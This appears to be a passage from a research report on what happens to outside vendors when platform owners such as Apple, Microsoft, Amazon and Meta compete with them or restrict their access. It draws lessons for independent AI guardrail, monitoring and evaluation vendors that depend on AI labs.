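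Total demand for photo-sharing apps therefore rose while the smaller developers did worse. Judged by the total alone, the integration would have looked good for outside developers. Li and Agarwal measured use, not revenue, so their results don't show how many small developers could afford to continue.

### Apple's 22 entries

Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple copies their product, after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that took over the functions of an outside app called Watson. Leyden (2026), in *Sherlocking*, studied 22 of Apple's entries into app markets between 2016 and 2021. Ten were separate apps, such as Translate, and twelve were operating system features, such as additions to Notes and the camera.

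Leyden used a language model to compare app descriptions, and counted an app as a competitor if its description was similar enough to that of Apple's product. The comparison group for each entry was similar apps in Google's store. For example, if fewer new iPhone apps appeared after Apple's entry but the number of new Android apps didn't change, Leyden attributed the fall to Apple. The data covered the nine months before and after each entry.

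On average, the number of new outside apps fell by 22%. The number of apps leaving the store didn't change on average, but it rose significantly in 27% of the markets and fell significantly in 32%. An app can stay in the store long after its developer has stopped working on it, because a listing costs very little to keep.

Established developers charged more after Apple arrived, even though Apple's products were free. Apple's entry raised the average price of their apps by $0.42, from $0.75. Most of the increase came from free apps that began to charge. A likely explanation is that Apple's free product attracted the users least willing to pay, so developers earned more by charging the rest. Some developers may also have kept their apps free to build an audience, and lost that reason once Apple was going to get most of the new users.

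When Apple built a feature into the operating system, competing apps' prices rose by $0.59 on average, compared with only $0.05 when it released a separate app. The share of apps that were free fell by 7.6 percentage points in the first case and hardly fell in the second. A built-in feature arrives with an update and can't be removed, whereas users have to find and download a separate app. However, about three-quarters of the individual markets showed no clear change in price, so a few markets account for most of the average increase.

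The apps that most closely resembled Apple's product saw their user ratings fall and received new ratings more slowly, while apps that resembled it less closely tended to gain on both measures. Estimates for the closest competitors are imprecise because there were few of them. No outside app was a near-copy of Apple's product, so the results may understate the effect on a tool that does exactly the same job as the platform owner's.

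### How firm Leyden's results are

The measured fall in new apps depends on which apps are counted. In a January 2026 draft, Leyden counted only apps that had ranked in a top-200 list on at least a tenth of the days they were available, and found a fall of 2.6%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The July version counts any app that made a list for even one day. Leyden sensibly made the change because new apps rarely meet the stricter condition, and Apple's entry might itself keep them off the lists. But the two results suggest that Apple's entry may mainly deter apps that would never have had many users. The drafts also differ in which of Apple's entries they cover and how they classify them, so the change in which apps are counted may not explain the whole difference.

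The evidence that Apple's entry increased demand also has a problem. Leyden uses the arrival of new ratings as a proxy for demand and finds that this proxy grew faster by 1.7 percentage points a month overall. But the separate estimates are 0.4 points for built-in features and −0.1 points for separate apps, and no average of the two gives 1.7. The price estimates don't have this problem.

Leyden treats Android apps as unaffected by Apple's entry into a market. Wen and Zhu's findings raise a further doubt, because they imply that Android developers react when Apple enters. If those developers also raised prices, in case Google followed Apple, comparing their apps with iPhone apps would understate how much Apple's entry raised prices on the iPhone. Leyden checked for cases where Google entered at the same time and for developers with apps in both stores, but neither check rules out a reaction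 to the threat of Google's entry.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Suppose Google releases a photo editor, and the developer of a competing app releases two major updates and raises its price but still loses half its users. A study of innovation would record an improvement, a study of prices an increase, and a study of survival no change. Only a study of usage would detect the loss of users. None of the studies measured developers' profits.

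The owner's effect on demand also varies. *Choosing Product Space* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) found that Apple's entry into a group of similar apps increased sales of the outside apps, while Google's entry reduced them. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) also found that Apple's launches helped outside developers and Google's harmed them. The Google results seem inconsistent with the case of Google Photos, which led developers to update their apps more often. Google Photos may have been unusual, or developers may have updated more while selling less.

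One possible reason the owners differ is that they chose different markets to enter. Leyden cites research by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues showing that Apple tends to enter categories where users are dissatisfied and developers have innovated little. An owner's product is more likely to bring in new users in those categories than in one like Amazon's bestsellers, where customers have already found something they like.

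Developers also differ in whether they can sell elsewhere. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) found that when Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers whose file-management apps were only in Apple's store worked harder on them, while developers who also had Android versions moved their effort to Google's store. A study of the iPhone alone would have counted the second group's response as a decline in innovation, although much of their work continued on Android. The first group may have worked harder on their iPhone apps because they had no alternative.

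Finally, an owner can make its product succeed by promoting it. Zhu and Liu saw many cases in which Amazon made itself the default seller even though a highly rated outside seller offered the same item for less, with comparable delivery. Leyden reports that studies of self-preferencing have found owners favoring their own products in search results and recommendations, with mixed effects on consumers. The studies of entry don't separate the effect of a good product from the effect of good placement, and a rule against biased rankings would remove only the effect of placement.

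### Screen Time and the parental-control apps

A platform owner that also writes the rules can go further and remove a competing product. Apple's removal of parental-control apps is especially relevant to AI because the apps were safety tools and Apple cited safety as its reason.

For years the iPhone gave parents only basic controls, and outside developers sold apps that did more. Many of these apps used mobile device management (MDM), a technology that lets an employer or school control the phones it issues. The MDM-based apps let a parent block particular games on a child's phone or turn off most of the phone's functions at bedtime.

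Apple added its own tool, Screen Time, to the iPhone's operating system in September 2018. It showed people how long they spent on each app and let parents set limits for their children. In April 2019, The New York Times reported, based on an analysis with the data company Sensor Tower, that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps over the previous year. Apple made some developers remove features that parents were paying for, and it removed other developers' apps from the store altogether.

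Apple replied that it had acted to protect children's privacy and security, not to limit competition. Mobile device management (MDM) could give a developer access to a child's location, browsing history and email accounts, and Apple considered it unacceptable for a company to have that much control over a customer's phone. Apple said it had begun looking into developers' use of MDM in early 2017 and had updated its guidelines that summer, about a year before it announced Screen Time. It also said it had given developers 30 days to change their apps and had removed only those that didn't comply.

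The developers objected that Apple had for years approved apps that used MDM, and that parents had knowingly installed them. Apple hadn't offered the developers another way to provide the same functions, while Screen Time could use parts of the operating system closed to outsiders. Two of the companies, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission.

In June 2019 Apple changed its rules to let parental-control apps use MDM in limited cases, provided their developers didn't sell the data or disclose it to third parties. The change came on the day news organizations reported that the US Justice Department had taken responsibility for a possible antitrust investigation of Apple, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

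Two official inquiries later found in the developers' favor. Russia's competition authority ruled against Apple in 2020, after the security company Kaspersky complained about restrictions on its Safe Kids app, and later fined Apple about $12 million. Apple disputed the decision. In the United States, the Democratic staff of the House antitrust subcommittee concluded in 2020 that Apple had used privacy to exclude rivals. Neither finding is ideal evidence of Apple's motives, since Kaspersky is a Russian company that complained to a Russian regulator, and the House staff were arguing for new laws.

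We can judge what Apple did without knowing its motives. The privacy risk was real, and a company that cared only about privacy might well have acted against some of these apps. But Apple's later rules show that it could address the risk by restricting what developers did with the data. If those restrictions were enough in June, it is hard to see why Apple needed to remove whole apps in the months before.

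In 2021 Apple released programming tools that let approved outside apps use Screen Time's controls. Apple designed them so that a developer could block an app on a child's phone without learning which app it was. This let parents have both privacy and a choice of suppliers, but only three years after Apple released Screen Time.

Leyden's 22 entries don't include Screen Time, and the average result, that few apps leave after Apple's entry, would have been a poor guide to what happened to parental-control developers. They faced a new competitor and a rule change at about the same time. Zhu (2019), in *Friends or foes?*, a survey of research on platform owners' entry, notes that antitrust action has rarely provided a remedy outside a few prominent cases, such as the US case against Microsoft and the European Union's fine on Google for favoring its own comparison-shopping service.

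### If a lab copies a small vendor's best feature

Suppose the furniture retailer's guardrail vendor is best known for a filter that finds hidden instructions in pasted emails, and the lab adds a similar filter to its model at no extra charge. The vendor would probably still be in business nine months later. But it would have more trouble winning new customers, because they would already have the lab's filter, and fewer start-ups would enter its market.

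If the vendor had been giving away a basic filter, it would probably stop, because most companies that wanted a free one would now use the lab's. The vendor would do better to concentrate on customers who need more, such as a bank with its own rules about which payments an agent can approve. This could be a reasonable business, but it would leave smaller companies relying on the lab.

The vendor would be in more trouble if the filter were its only product, or if it worked only with that lab's model. A vendor with customers on several labs' models could move its effort to the others, as the file-management developers did with Android. It might also benefit if the lab's announcement made more companies aware that they needed a guardrail. But large developers got most of that benefit in the Google Photos and Instagram cases, so a small vendor shouldn't count on it.

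These predictions are based on consumer apps and household goods, and may not hold for software sold to companies. Someone can install a second photo app in a minute, while a company has to test a second guardrail, connect it and get the cost approved, which makes a built-in filter harder to compete with. But a company that loses money when a filter fails has more reason to compare products carefully than someone choosing a photo app. If a start-up depends on investors who care mainly about growth, a fall in new business could close it even if its existing customers stayed.

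All of this assumes the lab doesn't restrict the vendor's access. If the vendor's tool depends on something only the lab can provide, such as a model's hidden reasoning, the parental-control case is a better guide than the averages. The lab could withdraw that access for a genuine security reason while launching its own monitor. The vendor would then need the lab to offer a safer form of access, and would have to stay in business until it did.

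## What happened to security vendors on Windows and software firms on the big clouds?

For twenty years, antivirus vendors have argued with Microsoft over access to Windows. Their products, like AI monitors and guardrails, have to observe activity on another company's platform and stop what looks harmful. Microsoft owns the platform, sells a competing product and decides how much outsiders can observe. Windows security is therefore probably the closest commercial parallel to AI safety tools, at least for tools that protect the customer who buys them.

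### What kernel access is

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory, files and hardware. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user mode, and must go through it to open a file or start another program. A driver is an add-on that runs inside the kernel, with the same powers as the kernel itself.

Suppose someone at the furniture retailer opens an infected attachment, which tries to start a second program, which then tries to overwrite the order files. Both actions go through the kernel, so a security product with a driver there can examine each request and block it before the kernel carries it out. The driver can also start before most malware runs, and malware in user mode has trouble disabling it.

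A security product that runs only in user mode can't react to kinds of events that Windows doesn't report to it. The advantage of user mode is that a bug usually crashes only the program it's in, while a bug in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer.

### The PatchGuard dispute

Some antivirus companies used to patch the Windows kernel, altering it so that Windows would send certain requests through their program first. Microsoft never supported this, and viruses used the same technique to hide. In 2005 Microsoft added PatchGuard to 64-bit Windows. It periodically checks whether protected parts of the kernel have been changed, and shuts the computer down if they have. Security companies could no longer patch the kernel, but they could still install drivers and use Microsoft's documented interfaces.

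Few people complained about PatchGuard at first because few used 64-bit Windows (Directions on Microsoft, 2007). The argument became public in 2006, when Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista and had just begun selling its own antivirus product, OneCare. McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting security companies out of vital parts of the system (Virus Bulletin, *McAfee joins Vista battle*, 2006). Symantec called PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out" (Mail & Guardian, *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe*, 2006).

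Symantec wanted documented ways to do what it had done by patching, such as filtering events when a program loads code into memory. It wasn't asking Microsoft to remove PatchGuard. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Competitors bicker over Vista's security features*, a Symantec representative says the company had raised the issue with Microsoft 18 months earlier. Losing the ability to patch mattered most for behavior monitoring. An antivirus program can recognize a known virus from the contents of a file, but a behavior monitor looks for suspicious sequences of actions, so it needs a fuller record of what programs are doing. An AI guardrail that matches known attacks would likewise lose less from restricted access than a monitor that tries to spot new ones.

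Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, told eWeek that the vendors wanted "to keep the patients sick so they can keep serving up the medicine". He argued more convincingly that virus writers would be the first to use any off switch for PatchGuard, and that Windows can't tell good code from bad once the code is inside the kernel. Microsoft's own antivirus product had no exemption. Sophos, a British competitor of Symantec, said it didn't feel locked out of anything. So PatchGuard wasn't a simple case of a platform owner favoring itself, although Microsoft stood to gain if its rivals' most advanced features stopped working.

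The European Commission took up the vendors' concerns. In October 2006 Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, announced a compromise in which Microsoft would keep PatchGuard but create new kernel-level interfaces for security companies and offer them worldwide (Microsoft, *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*, 2006). Symantec and McAfee soon complained that they had received neither details nor a timetable, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Meeting with Security ISVs over Vista Kernel*. Microsoft published a draft in December and delivered the finished interfaces with Vista's first service pack in early 2008, more than a year after Vista went on sale to businesses. Unlike a large vendor, a start-up with one product might not be able to wait that long.

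A second dispute concerned Windows Security Center, a dashboard that warns people when their protection is off or out of date. Symantec wanted its customers to see only Symantec's dashboard. Under the compromise, an outside product could take over a particular warning from Windows, which would resume sending it if the customer removed the product. A lab could similarly let an outside guardrail replace its built-in filter, and turn the filter back on if the guardrail fails.

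Such an arrangement relies on the outside product reporting its status accurately. In test versions of Vista, Symantec's software gave Windows incorrect information about its status. Sophos told the Mail & Guardian that it believed Symantec was doing this deliberately to suppress Microsoft's warnings, though Symantec's software soon stopped doing it.

### Free antivirus, then built-in antivirus

Microsoft's paid antivirus product, OneCare, failed. It cost about $50 a year and had less than 2% of the market in 2008, when Microsoft announced plans to replace it with a free product, Microsoft Security Essentials. Symantec's shares fell by 9% and McAfee's by almost 7% after the announcement. Microsoft said the free product was for the 50% to 60% of PC users who had no antivirus software or wouldn't pay for it, and released it as a separate download in 2009.

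Several competitors warned that building Microsoft's free antivirus program, Security Essentials, into Windows would break competition law. Microsoft built it into Windows 8 in 2012 under the name Windows Defender. Competitors had also said the free product wasn't very good, and for a while they were right. In June 2013 the testing laboratory AV-TEST gave Security Essentials a protection score of zero, the lowest possible. By early 2018 Microsoft's product had won the laboratory's top award. In April 2026 Microsoft told Windows 11 users that most of them don't need another company's antivirus software (Windows Latest, 2026). A vendor whose main selling point is being better than the platform owner's tool may therefore have only a few years to find a different selling point.

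The Russian company Kaspersky objected to how Microsoft treated rival products after Defender became part of Windows. *Microsoft Dodges Antitrust Threat With Windows 10 Antivirus Tweaks* (Meyer, 2017) reports that Windows 10 updates disabled antivirus programs Microsoft considered incompatible, and that outside companies had only a week to prepare for an update. Kaspersky also said Microsoft had stopped it from showing its own renewal reminders. This probably cost Kaspersky sales, since customers whose subscriptions have just run out may well settle for Defender, which is free. Microsoft replied that it worked with antivirus companies to identify compatible versions and discussed upcoming changes with more than 80 vendors (ITPro, *Kaspersky drops antitrust complaints against Microsoft*, 2017).

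Kaspersky took its concerns to Russia's competition authority in December 2015, and filed complaints with the European Commission and Germany's cartel office in June 2017. Two months later Microsoft gave way, agreeing to give antivirus companies more time to test their products before Windows updates and to let them send their own renewal notices. Windows would also keep reminding customers about an expired product until they renewed it or chose another (The Register, *Kaspersky drops antivirus antitrust complaints against Microsoft*, 2017).

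These concessions were useful, but getting them took 20 months and complaints in three jurisdictions. The dispute was about notice periods and pop-up messages, not access to the kernel. A lab could similarly leave an outside guardrail's access intact but update its model with too little notice for the vendor to adapt.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to businesses, sent out a faulty update to its main product, Falcon. Falcon's driver ran inside the Windows kernel, and the update made it look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. The error crashed about 8.5 million PCs. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

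Microsoft soon blamed Europe for the access to Windows that allowed the CrowdStrike outage, saying it had agreed in 2009 to give security companies the same access it had itself (*Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown*). The Internet Governance Project (2024) also argued that public policy had contributed to the outage. It traced the problem to Microsoft's concessions over Vista, which it dated to 2009 instead of 2006.

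Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's EU agreement means it will be hard to avoid CrowdStrike-like calamities* describes terms that require Microsoft to document the interfaces its own security products use and let rivals use them. On that reading, Microsoft could have closed the kernel to other companies if it had also moved Defender out and given everyone the same replacement, although the article concluded that it couldn't legally keep outsiders out. Apple had started doing something similar on the Mac in 2019. The agreement discouraged Microsoft from restricting its rivals because it would have had to accept the same restrictions itself.

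### Moving security products out of the kernel

After the outage, Microsoft chose to build a replacement. It met with security companies in September 2024 and let some of them try an early version from July 2025. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) lists the partners, including CrowdStrike. Microsoft made the finished platform generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

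Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) describes the Windows endpoint security platform (endpoints are devices such as laptops and servers). Windows collects information about kernel activity and passes it to the vendor's security product, which runs in user mode. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks resources that programs use). The product can block events as well as observe them. Windows has ways to recover if the product causes trouble at startup.

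Seven outside companies have said when they will adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use it by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects to have a preview of Defender on the platform in the first quarter of 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the move out of the kernel will be partial. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel.

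Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved the security companies in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favoring Defender. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft's David Weston acknowledged that "we compete with the vendors" but said Microsoft's interest was in making them successful. CRN reported that, for now, vendors can use the platform or stay in the kernel.

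A vendor that notices a new kind of attack can today write a driver to look for it. If it relied entirely on Microsoft's new platform, it might have to ask Microsoft, a competitor, to report another kind of event, which would reveal what it was working on, and then wait for the change. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, by researchers at a company that sells endpoint security, used a kernel debugger to test what the platform can and can't yet do. Outsiders can do this kind of checking because Windows runs on computers they control, but they can't attach a debugger to a model that runs on a lab's servers.

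Microsoft also requires the companies in its antivirus program to test their incident response and release updates gradually, SecurityWeek reports. These rules seem reasonable after the outage, even though Microsoft competes with the companies that must follow them. Outside vendors would be best protected if Defender depended on the same platform, since any gap would then hurt Microsoft's product too. It is too early to know whether Defender will give up its own kernel access.

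An AI monitoring vendor is in a weaker position than CrowdStrike. A security company that dislikes Microsoft's new platform can keep its driver, at least for now, and needs only the customer's permission to install it. A vendor that wants a model's hidden chain of thought has no comparable fallback, and customers can't grant access to it because the lab doesn't give it to them either.

### Consumer antivirus and corporate security

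Companies that sold antivirus software to consumers responded to competition from free products largely by merging. Avast bought AVG in 2016. Symantec sold its corporate business to the chipmaker Broadcom for $10.7 billion in 2019 and kept the Norton consumer brand. It then bought Avira, and in 2022 it merged with Avast. The combined company, Gen Digital, owns Norton, Avast, AVG and Avira.

The UK's competition authority investigated the merger with Avast and allowed it, partly because it considered Microsoft's built-in protection as good as, or better than, many specialists' products. Microsoft's entry helped justify a merger that left customers with fewer independent suppliers. Regulators could reason the same way about mergers between AI guardrail vendors if the labs' free guardrails become good enough.

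Gen made a healthy profit on revenue of $3.94 billion in the year to March 2025, but its sales had grown by only about 5% in three years. Norton and Avast had combined revenue of about $3.7 billion in the year before they merged to form Gen. The company had also come to rely on products that Defender doesn't replace, such as protection against identity theft. Leyden's study of Apple found fewer newcomers and higher prices after the platform owner's entry, and consumer antivirus looks broadly similar. The old brands still make money from people willing to pay, but it is hard to name an important new one.

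CrowdStrike's revenue was $3.95 billion in the year to January 2025, almost the same as Gen's and up from $481 million five years earlier. It kept about 97% of its existing subscription revenue even after the outage. Some customers must have been angry, but replacing security software on thousands of computers is a lot of work, and they may also have thought Falcon was still the best product available.

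Selling to businesses didn't protect every vendor. McAfee sold its corporate division to a private equity firm in 2021. BlackBerry bought Cylance, a fast-growing maker of corporate antivirus software, for $1.4 billion in 2019. It sold Cylance six years later for $160 million plus some shares in the buyer. Microsoft became the largest supplier. The research firm IDC put Microsoft's share of the corporate endpoint market at about 26% in 2023, and *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader* (Lefferts, 2026) advertised another favorable IDC assessment in October 2026.

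Several things could explain why independent companies have done better in the corporate market. Most people can't tell whether their antivirus software works, so free software that is already running is good enough for them. A large company has specialists who compare products, uses Macs and Linux servers as well as Windows PCs, and could lose a lot from a break-in. It may also pay for people to investigate alerts overnight. The revenue figures don't show which of these explanations are right, but all of them suggest that a bank would be a better customer for an independent AI monitor than a small shop would be.

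### Elastic and MongoDB against Amazon

Cloud companies rent out computing power and also sell software that runs on it, so they both supply and compete with the firms whose software their customers use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud, also began selling some of those firms' own open-source software as a service.

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of text and logs. The software's license let anyone use the code commercially, and in 2015 Amazon launched a paid service based on that code. Elastic sued in 2019 over Amazon's use of the Elasticsearch name. In January 2021 Elastic stopped releasing new versions under the old license and switched to terms that prevented a cloud company from simply reselling the software.

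A new license doesn't apply to code a company has already released under an old one. Amazon copied the last version of Elasticsearch released under the old terms and developed it separately, as a fork called OpenSearch. Elastic and Amazon settled the lawsuit in 2022, and Amazon stopped using the Elasticsearch name for its service. In 2024 Elastic added an open-source license again, and Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit. Elastic had cleared up the confusion over names, but it still had to compete with a product built from its own code.

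In October 2018, the database company MongoDB changed its license to require anyone selling its database as a service to publish the code for the entire service, including the software for managing and backing it up. Large cloud companies were unlikely to do that. Three months later, Amazon introduced a competing service, DocumentDB, and MongoDB's shares fell by more than 10%. DocumentDB imitated the interface of MongoDB's database, so many applications written for MongoDB could connect to it instead. The new license didn't apply because Amazon hadn't copied the database itself.

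MongoDB's better defense was its own hosted service, Atlas, which runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Amazon's competing service, DocumentDB, ran only on Amazon's cloud and supported only some of MongoDB's features. Atlas brought in about 70% of MongoDB's revenue in the year to January 2025. An AI testing company with open-source software could restrict its license, as Elastic and MongoDB did. That might stop a lab from taking its future code, but it won't stop the lab's engineers from writing software that accepts the same test files.

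### Datadog and Snowflake

Datadog and Snowflake didn't open-source their main products, so Amazon couldn't take their code. But both companies rented servers from cloud providers that sold directly competing products.

Datadog is the cloud business most like an AI monitor. It collects measurements such as error rates and response times from a customer's systems and alerts engineers when something goes wrong. Amazon's CloudWatch does much of the same work and comes with AWS. Datadog depends on CloudWatch for some of its data, but customers also install Datadog's own software on the servers they rent. Amazon would find it hard to block that software without interfering with its own customers' systems. A guardrail on the retailer's side of the API has similar protection.

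Snowflake stores and analyzes companies' data and competes with Amazon's Redshift and Google's BigQuery. It ran on AWS first and later added Microsoft's and Google's clouds. In 2020 it promised to spend at least $1.2 billion on AWS over five years, so Amazon would earn money even when Redshift lost customers to Snowflake.

Elastic, MongoDB, Datadog and Snowflake each had revenue of about $600 million at around the same time. Their annual reports show how they did over the next four years.

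| Company | Starting year | Revenue | Four years later | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | to April 2021 | $608 million | $1.48 billion | 25% |
| MongoDB | to January 2021 | $590 million | $2.01 billion | 36% |
| Datadog | 2020 | $604 million | $2.68 billion | 45% |
| Snowflake | to January 2021 | $592 million | $3.63 billion | 57% |

Elastic, whose code Amazon could legally copy, had the slowest revenue growth, and the two companies that had kept their code private grew fastest. This fits the idea that copying hurt Elastic, but a comparison of four companies in different markets can't establish it, and Elastic's 25% a year is still good growth. Only Datadog made a profit in the last year shown. The other three made losses, including about $1.3 billion at Snowflake, and could keep going partly because investors were willing to fund them.

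### What the survivors had in common

The survivors' most obvious common feature is that they worked on several platforms. MongoDB, Datadog, Snowflake and Elastic sell on all three big clouds, and CrowdStrike protects Macs and Linux machines as well as Windows. Customers get something the platform owner has little reason to supply, since Amazon gains little by making it easy to monitor servers at Google.

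Docker is a counterexample. It popularized containers, which package a program so that it runs the same way on any cloud, and it hoped to make its money from managing them. But Google released Kubernetes, a free system for managing large numbers of containers, and all the big clouds ended up selling services based on it. Docker's support for every cloud didn't help once they all offered the same free substitute. It sold its container management business in 2019, though it later recovered with tools for individual programmers. An AI guardrail that works with five labs' models could have the same problem if all five labs include a decent guardrail of their own.

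Hard-to-copy data is another likely advantage. CrowdStrike uses what it learns from attacks on one customer to protect the rest, and a company with years of records in Snowflake is reluctant to move them. But Symantec collected information about attacks from well over 100 million devices and still sold its corporate business, while Microsoft was collecting information from even more devices. MongoDB did well without any special data about threats or customers. Data probably helps a vendor only if the platform owner can't collect the same data. For an AI monitor, that would mean records of how agents fail across several labs' models, or of what happened inside customers' businesses afterwards, because each lab can already observe its own model's traffic.

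The survivors may also have benefited from buyers who distrusted the platform owner's tool. Some companies don't want the supplier of their operating system to be the only one checking it for attacks, and they had good reason to worry about Microsoft. In April 2024 a US government review board called its security culture inadequate, after Chinese hackers had broken into officials' email. But Microsoft already had the largest share of the corporate endpoint market, and it kept winning customers. Many companies were already paying for Defender as part of a larger package of Microsoft software, so a rival's product had to be worth its full price as an addition. Distrust can also hurt independent vendors. In 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's products over the company's links to Russia.

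Snowflake's case suggests another condition, that the platform owner earns money when the outsider does well. This isn't sufficient either. Elastic ran part of its own hosted service on AWS, so Amazon was already earning infrastructure fees from it when it launched a competing service to earn the software revenue as well.

None of these conditions guarantees survival, and a vendor can do without at least some of them, but they seem to work best together. A monitor that runs on several platforms gathers data that no single platform owner has, which gives a cautious buyer a reason to pay for it beyond distrust of the owner. The vendor also needs continued access to the platforms, which in the Windows cases depended partly on pressure from competition authorities.

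### The companies missing from the comparison

All of this reasoning suffers from survivorship bias because it draws only on companies that succeeded. CrowdStrike, Datadog, MongoDB, Elastic and Snowflake are easy to study because they grew large enough to go public and publish their accounts. Companies that closed after two years left few records, and many of them may also have supported several clouds.

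Suppose 50 start-ups compete with the clouds, 45 of them work on several clouds, and only 5 of the 50 survive, all of them from that group of 45. This pattern would tell us very little about whether working on several clouds helps. The survival rate among the 45 is only 11%, and if the other 5 companies had the same chance, there would still be a 55% probability that none of them survived.

Spending on cloud computing and security grew quickly during these years, so a company could lose market share to Amazon or Microsoft and still increase its sales. An AI safety vendor might not have that advantage if labs include more of its functions for free before customers are used to paying for them.

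A study that started with a complete list of companies from some past date would be more reliable than the history of a few famous winners. It could use the membership of Microsoft's SecureIT Alliance, which had more than a hundred members in 2006, according to the Mail & Guardian. The study would count how many of them are still independent and examine what distinguished those from the rest.

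## What happened to outside tools that watched the platforms themselves?

CrowdStrike and Microsoft compete, but both want Windows computers to be safe, as do their customers. Interests can conflict when a tool's users want to know whether the platform itself does harm. A reporter who tracks false rumors on Facebook needs Facebook's data, and may use it to publish something that drives advertisers away. Social networks supplied such data fairly freely in the 2010s and later restricted it. How they treated researchers and journalists is probably a better guide to the future of AI evaluators than what happened to antivirus companies.

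### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a start-up whose software measured how people reacted to public posts on Facebook. Publishers used it to see which of their stories were doing well, and reporters and academics used it to trace how false stories spread. According to *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), a comparison of misinformation on Twitter and Facebook, it covered more than 6 million pages and groups. These included every page or group with at least 100,000 followers or members, and some smaller ones that users had asked CrowdTangle to add. For each post it gave total shares, comments and reactions, but no information about the people who shared, commented or reacted.

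Facebook bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and made it free. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reports that it then ran "quasi-independently" inside Facebook under its co-founder, Brandon Silverman, until 2021. Facebook owned the tool, paid for it and controlled the data, but CrowdTangle's users still decided what to publish.

Roose, a New York Times columnist, was one of those users. He regularly posted lists of the ten Facebook posts with the most engagement, and right-wing commentators and news outlets almost always dominated them. According to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* (2021), Facebook objected that engagement counts only clicks and reactions, and that a list based on reach, the number of people who see a post, would be more accurate. The objection was reasonable, since a post that infuriates a small group can collect many comments.

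The executives worried about press coverage as well as accuracy. One complained internally that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative", Gizmodo reported. Several proposed adding data on reach, Facebook's preferred measure, to CrowdTangle in the hope that reporters would cite it instead. Silverman replied that his team had already tried this, and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of the reach lists too, according to Nieman Lab.

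In April 2021 Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team, moved the tool into the group that fights misinformation and hate speech, and took day-to-day control away from Silverman, who left later that year. He told Poynter (2022) that he had since been asked to help draft a law requiring large social networks in the US to offer something like CrowdTangle. Senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access, but Congress hasn't passed it.

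Meta, formerly Facebook, closed CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. It said a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, gave a more complete picture. The company had owned CrowdTangle for eight years, and for most of that time users could have believed the purchase hadn't harmed them. Owning the tool meant the company could close it, so it didn't need to stop anyone from publishing.

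### What the Meta Content Library leaves out

The Content Library is better than CrowdTangle in some ways. It shows how often people viewed a post, which is close to the reach figure that executives had wanted to publish. But Meta opened it only to approved researchers at universities and nonprofits, so most newsrooms lost access. Researchers generally have to analyze the data inside a secure system instead of downloading it. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that collected Facebook data from early 2022 until CrowdTangle closed. The Content Library didn't work with the project's software, and the team couldn't build an alternative in time. For Instagram, the team switched to scraping (using software to copy what a website displays), which it found less reliable.

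Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe a more systematic test in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. During the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, their research team ran fake accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post the recommendation feeds showed them. The researchers then requested the same posts through the Content Library and TikTok's equivalent. They could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts, as they report in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026).

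Most of the missing Instagram posts came from accounts with too few followers to meet Meta's threshold. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts. Some posts had reached millions of people before they became unavailable, so a researcher looking for harmful content would miss some of the most important examples.

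Even for the posts they could access, researchers got only part of the data. Instagram sends 236 data fields to a user's browser for a single post, and researchers could get 100 of them. TikTok sends 186 and gave researchers 32. The missing fields were largely those recording the company's own decisions, such as whether it had labeled a post or shown it to fewer people. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal about how people use the platforms but much less about how the companies treat their posts. Meta also limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

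These figures don't measure what researchers lost when CrowdTangle closed, because Bekavac and Palmieri used what users saw as their baseline. CrowdTangle also left out most small accounts and might have done as badly. Meta and TikTok have changed the scope of their tools since the test. But AI evaluators could face the same problem, since a lab could admit every applicant and still leave out the records that mattered most.

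### The Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University studied Facebook without relying on its data tools. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, so the researchers could check Facebook's public library of political ads against what people had seen. Laura Edelson, who led the work, said it had uncovered systemic flaws in the library, Verdict reported.

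In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its APIs. It accused them of scraping data in violation of its terms of service (Wagner and Nix, 2021, *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project*). Facebook also said it had acted to protect people's privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Fortune, 2021).

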